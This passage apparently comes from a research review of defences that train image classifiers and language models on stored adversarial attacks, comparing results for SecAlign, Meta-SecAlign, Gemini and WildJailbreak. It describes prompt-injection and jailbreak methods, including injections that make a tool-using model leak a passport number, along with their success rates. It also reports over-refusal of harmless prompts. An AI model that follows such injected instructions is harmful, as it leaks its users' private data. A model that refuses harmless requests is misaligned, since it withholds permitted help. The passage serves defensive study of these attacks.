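When the attacker had the model's parameters, PGD with enough steps reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. PubDef is therefore unsuitable for models that run on users' own devices, where an attacker could extract the parameters.

Query-based attacks also defeat this defence unless the developer adds a second one. The table gives accuracy under the Square attack, which randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss. The attacker could see the model's confidence scores and query it up to 1,000 times per image.

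| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.2% | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 67.3% | 41.0% | 57.6% |
| PubDef | 8.8% | 0.3% | 32.3% |

Sitawarin and colleagues then added a defence by Qin and co-authors (2021), which adds random noise to every input. With the larger of two noise levels on CIFAR-10, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 78.9% for the adversarially trained model and 66.2% for the ordinary model. With less noise, the adversarially trained model was slightly more accurate than PubDef, at 76.5% compared with 75.6%. Noise accounts for most of PubDef's protection here, and it lowers clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. An attacker who knows about the noise can average it out over more queries, and 1,000 queries is a tenth of the limit in Yan and colleagues' attacks.

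Sitawarin and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains a private source model, though they say this might get around the defence. A well-funded attacker could collect images and have the target label them. Wang and Yu's results suggest that the best private model to build is a twin of the target, trained with the defender's own recipe and the same public sources. Twins were the strongest sources in most of their tests. PubDef's code is public, so the main obstacle is the training data.

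### Defended models as attack sources

Private attackers may prefer a defended source for another reason. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested whether adversarial training makes attacks computed on a model transfer better. It used four small ImageNet architectures as sources, three convolutional and one transformer, and eight larger architectures as targets. Each source and target architecture had an ordinary version and a version adversarially trained with the fast method of Shafahi and colleagues.

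The attack, MIG, averages the source model's gradient over 20 copies of the image that range from black to full brightness, and adds momentum across steps. The perturbation budget was 16/255. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 images, averaged over 32 source-target pairs.

| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

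Attacks generated from adversarially trained source models were more effective than attacks generated from ordinary ones, by 35 points against adversarially trained targets and 6 points against ordinary targets. This held within convolutional networks, within transformers and between the two families. Comparing results across the two kinds of target is less useful, because adversarially trained models also misclassify more clean images.

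In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues found the opposite. Their adversarially trained Inception v3 produced weaker transferred images than the ordinary one. The attack explains part of the difference. They used Step-LL, which relies only on the gradient at the clean image, and one-step training makes that gradient misleading. A multi-step attack also uses gradients further from the clean image. In the single experiment reported in this section's first table, the same defended source was the weaker one for one-step attacks on a defended target and the stronger one for multi-step attacks.

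*Defense That Attacks* proposes that adversarial training makes different models rely on similar image features. Ordinary networks can each rely on different fragile patterns, which a small perturbation destroys, so a perturbation that fools one network may miss the patterns another uses. Networks that have learned to ignore fragile patterns have fewer features left to use, so damaging those features harms all of these networks.

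Several experiments agree that attacks from defended sources are especially harmful to defended targets, but the evidence for ordinary targets is less consistent. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Yu found that PGD images from a network trained on multi-step attacks left an ordinary network with 75.1% accuracy, while PGD images from another ordinary network left it with 22.9%. Those tests used half the perturbation budget and a different attack, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Djilani and colleagues had found a smaller average gain from robust sources, 6.49 percentage points.

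Sitawarin and colleagues found that ℓ∞-robust models produced the strongest transferred attacks, most clearly on CIFAR-100. Developers who publish adversarially trained models therefore give attackers better source models. A developer training on stored attacks should include at least one robust source model, as PubDef does.

### How training settings change the result

A model's resistance to transferred attacks also depends on ordinary training settings. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied the learning rate (the size of each parameter update), batch size, momentum and weight decay in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transferred attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%.

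They explain this by the model's smoothness, meaning how slowly its gradient changes as the image changes. Training with large updates tends to end in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, and such models also tend to be smooth in their inputs. Small updates let training settle in sharper regions and produce less smooth models.

For an attacker who can query the model, an earlier result gives a lower limit on the size of perturbation needed:

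$$\|\delta\|\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\|g\|}-2\sigma\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

Here g is the gradient at the clean image, c is how much the loss must rise before the model makes a mistake, and σ measures how fast the gradient can change, so a smoother model has a smaller σ. If c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, the limit is 0.4 for σ = 0.4 and 0.2 for σ = 1.2. The less smooth model may therefore fail under a perturbation half as large, and a query attack can find that perturbation.

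A transfer attacker computes the perturbation on a different model from the target, usually a smooth one. If the target is less smooth, the source model's gradients don't predict the direction of the target's gradients, and the perturbation is more likely to fail.

The mathematical argument for this second half is weaker than the experiments. Zimmer and Karame derive an upper limit on the probability that an attack transfers, and state that this limit falls as the target becomes less smooth. In their formula, however, a less smooth target (a larger σ) raises the limit if everything else stays the same. The limit falls only if the two models' gradients become dissimilar enough to outweigh this. They measured the link between regularisation and gradient similarity, but a lower limit still would not prove that fewer attacks succeed.

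Developers can make a model resist transferred attacks in this way without removing any harmful perturbations, as happened by accident with v3-adv. An attacker who can query the model then finds those perturbations more easily. Zimmer and Karame found settings that improve robustness to both transferred and query-based attacks at once, with the largest gains for models whose training and predictions are spread over several machines.

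These effects complicate comparisons between source models, since two classifiers trained on the same attacks with different learning rates may differ in transfer robustness. Learning rate seems to have little effect on PubDef. Sitawarin and colleagues tried rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found no significant change in performance, though a fourfold range may be too narrow to reveal one.

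## Do fixed sets of attacks protect language models any better?

Training on a fixed set of attacks protects language models well against similar attacks, but much less against attacks recomputed on the trained model. Google trained Gemini 2.5 partly on stored attacks. A separate test set of stored attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers ran their attack programs against Gemini 2.5 itself, the strongest one succeeded up to 94.6% of the time.

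A language model responds to text called a prompt. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model breaks its developer's safety rules. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but an attacker has hidden instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. The developer collects prompts containing these attacks in advance, pairs each with the answer the model should have given, and fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on this smaller dataset. The right answer is usually a refusal for a jailbreak and a response to the user's own request for an injection.

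### What carries over from images

The comparison with image classifiers comes partly from the defenders themselves. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, start from the two-level objective of adversarial training and replace the inner maximisation with a simple fixed attack 𝒜:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\,\mathcal A(\hat x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x̂ is the original text and y holds the answers used in training. They point out that classifier training creates new attacks for every batch, while SecAlign creates all of them in advance. Training the parameters θ can't weaken these attacks, as with a static source model. But SecAlign's attacks are created by a program rather than a model, which pastes an instruction from one example in a public dataset into the data of another.

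Text has no equivalent of the perturbation budget. Chen and colleagues let the attacker insert an instruction of any length, so the worst case can't be found by searching a small region around the input. The attack also carries meaning, and that meaning depends on its source. "Do dinosaurs exist?" is a normal question from a user but an injection in a document the user wants summarised. The model therefore has to learn whose instructions to follow, whereas an image classifier only has to ignore noise. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, also caution that adversarial training for language models differs in important ways from training on perturbations.

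The outputs differ too. An ImageNet classifier chooses among a thousand labels, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can write about 10⁴⁷ different answers that are ten pieces long. Chen and colleagues argue that raising the probability of the right answer therefore does little to lower the probability of the particular answer an attacker wants. SecAlign trains on both answers, with this loss:

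$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the answer to the user's request, y_l is the answer to the injected instruction, and x is the attacked prompt. π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model give to an answer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, the two models agree, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, the value used in the paper, reducing the log-probability of y_l by 100 while keeping that of y_w the same brings the loss almost to zero.

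### Injections in a fixed format

SecAlign's training set contains only two simple kinds of injection. Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on other hand-written injections and on optimised ones, which a program tailors to the finished model using its parameters. Hand-written injections succeeded up to 51% of the time on the original Llama3-8B-Instruct and never on the SecAlign version. The success rate of optimised injections fell from 97% to 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct and from 89% to 1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

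These results are much better than anything ensemble adversarial training achieved against white-box attacks, and Chen and colleagues suggest that language models may be easier to secure than classifiers. However, the main test used only 208 examples and one injected instruction, to print a fixed phrase.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) followed up with larger models in *Meta-SecAlign*. They found that applying SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct damaged the model's ability to do ordinary work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the model completes tasks with tools such as email, the share of tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

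The stored attacks were part of the cause. SecAlign always placed the injection at the end of the data, and the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When the system prompt also contained instructions, the user's own request came last, so the model returned an empty answer. Meta-SecAlign places about half of the injections at the start of the data instead. It also uses the original model's own answers as training targets, because training on answers in another model's style would change more than security. The model's score on AgentDojo rose to 84.5%. Across eight benchmarks of general ability, the largest loss was 2.7 percentage points.

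The table gives attack success rates for the undefended model and both defences. The hand-written and optimised injections use the same AlpacaFarm benchmark.

| Model and attack | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, hand-written injections | 95.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, optimised on the model under test | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, optimised on the model under test | 87.0% | 28.8% | 20.7% |

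Hand-written attacks almost never worked on the 70B model after either kind of training, but optimised attacks still worked about half the time. Changing the benchmark mattered much less than changing the attack. On five other benchmarks of fixed injections, some with tools that never appeared in training, attacks on the 70B Meta-SecAlign model succeeded at most 4% of the time.

The 28.8% for SecAlign on an 8B model is also well above the original paper's 8%. The two papers used different versions of Llama and different training setups, so the attack may not explain the gap. Chen and colleagues write in the second paper that their model, like existing defences, remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

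### Gemini and attacks from its predecessor

Google DeepMind's work comes closer to training on a static source model, because its attacks were computed on a model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how they built the training set:

1. They wrote a large and varied collection of synthetic conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to private information, such as a passport number.
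2. They ran automated attack programs to find injections that made the model send this information to an attacker, and used the successful ones to generate thousands more.
3. They produced a safe answer for each attack by adding a warning to the model's prompt, and kept only answers that did the user's task and ignored the injection.

They fine-tuned the model on these pairs and added a stage of reinforcement learning. The training set included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so they could test whether the protection carried over.

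Shi and colleagues connect their work to adversarial examples in general. Treating the older Gemini as a static source model is an inference, but the results follow the pattern seen with images. The stored test, in which the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, had 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 and used five tools not in the training set.

Next, they ran three attack programs directly against Gemini 2.5. Each program had to find one piece of text that worked across many conversations, without knowing the private information in them. The table gives the success rate of each program's best text on conversations the program had not used in its search.

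| Tool | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (not in training) | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (not in training) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 percentage points that Shi and colleagues report as "approximately 47%". They write that without the second test they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. TAP reached a 94.6% success rate with 2,160 queries and no access to the model's parameters.

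The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training set, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to attack with ordinary language, which would hide some of the benefit of the training. They also used the same attack programs to build the training set and to test the model, so the results may overstate its resistance to other kinds of attack.

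The 0% for Beam Search on the calendar tool is poor evidence of robustness, since TAP found a text that succeeded 94.6% of the time in the same setting. On image classifiers, this pattern suggests that the weaker attack was misled. Shi and colleagues suspected something similar in an earlier experiment with eight external defences, such as filters and warnings, around Gemini 2.0. In 8 of 24 combinations of defence and attack program, attacks adapted to the defence did worse than attacks prepared on the undefended model. They compare this result with gradient masking in classifiers.

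An external defence, a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information, helped far more than the training did. On Gemini 2.5, it cut TAP's success on the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0, so the warning accounts for most of the protection. But it could stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues think it may be overfitted to their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra action from the model.

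### A large collection of jailbreaks

If a model learns only the attacks it sees, a developer can try to collect more of them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) drew 5,700 groups of jailbreak tactics from logs of real chatbot conversations and had two language models, Mixtral-8×7B and GPT-4, use them to disguise harmful requests. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with answers. The prompts include disguised harmful requests, plain harmful requests, and harmless prompts that resemble each kind.

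The paper fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, with or without 200,000 from WildJailbreak. The first two result columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless look-alike prompts that the model refused.

| Safety data added | Held-out WildJailbreak prompts | Jailbreaks from another collection | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
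| All four types | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Harmful requests only, plain and disguised | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Plain requests only, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |

Against the model trained on the full dataset, jailbreaks from another collection succeeded about eight times as often as held-out prompts made by the same process. Image classifiers show a similar weakness when their training leaves out attacks from one kind of source model, though *WildTeaming at Scale* doesn't draw that comparison. The paper's main results include no attacks adapted to the trained model, so the 14.0% success rate for fixed prompts from the other collection is not an estimate of the worst case.

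When trained without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks. It had learned a surface feature that the stored attacks shared, as SecAlign's model had learned the position of the injections. With harmless examples in the training data, refusals stayed rare, and the model scored only 1.7% lower on a test of general usefulness than a model given the same training without safety data.

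### Refreshing the attacks

Updating the attacks as the model changes takes far more computation for text than for images. SecAlign's training took about 8 GPU-hours on a 7B model. Chen and colleagues estimate that optimising the attacks against the model during fine-tuning would take thousands of GPU-hours, even on their small dataset, because one optimised attack takes more than half an hour. SecAlign therefore needs less computation partly because its attacks are much simpler, not only because they are stored.

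Developers can refresh the attacks less often. Mazeika and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ge and co-authors (2023) that generated new attacks four times during training. Mazeika and colleagues' own method, R2D2, keeps a pool of attacks and continues to improve them against the model as it trains, instead of starting each attack again. They took the idea from fast adversarial training for image classifiers. ATTA works in much the same way, carrying perturbations over from one epoch to the next.

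Mazeika and colleagues reported that R2D2 had the best robustness at the time against one strong optimised attack. But in their comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, no defence worked against every attack.

Fixed attacks are also a weak test of models that were not trained on stored attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) examined 12 published defences for language models and found that none withstood strong adaptive attackers. The original tests had used fixed or weaker attacks, which made the defences look much better.

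*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a possible exception. Consistency training teaches a model to treat a disguised request the same way as the plain one. The paper compares two versions, ACT and BCT. The adaptive attacker is another model, trained from scratch against each defended model.

| Model | Attack | Undefended | ACT | BCT |
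|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Fixed templates | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Adaptive attacker | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed templates | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Adaptive attacker | 100% | 0% | 30% |

The undefended GPT-OSS-20B looks fairly safe under fixed templates but fails almost completely against the adaptive attacker. ACT held up on both models, while Gemini 2.5 and Meta-SecAlign did not in their own adaptive tests. But the attacker trained on only 15 harmful requests and used a single method, and one method can fail where another succeeds. Beam Search's success rate, for example, fell from 98.6% on Gemini 2.0 to 0% on Gemini 2.5, in a setting where another attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time.
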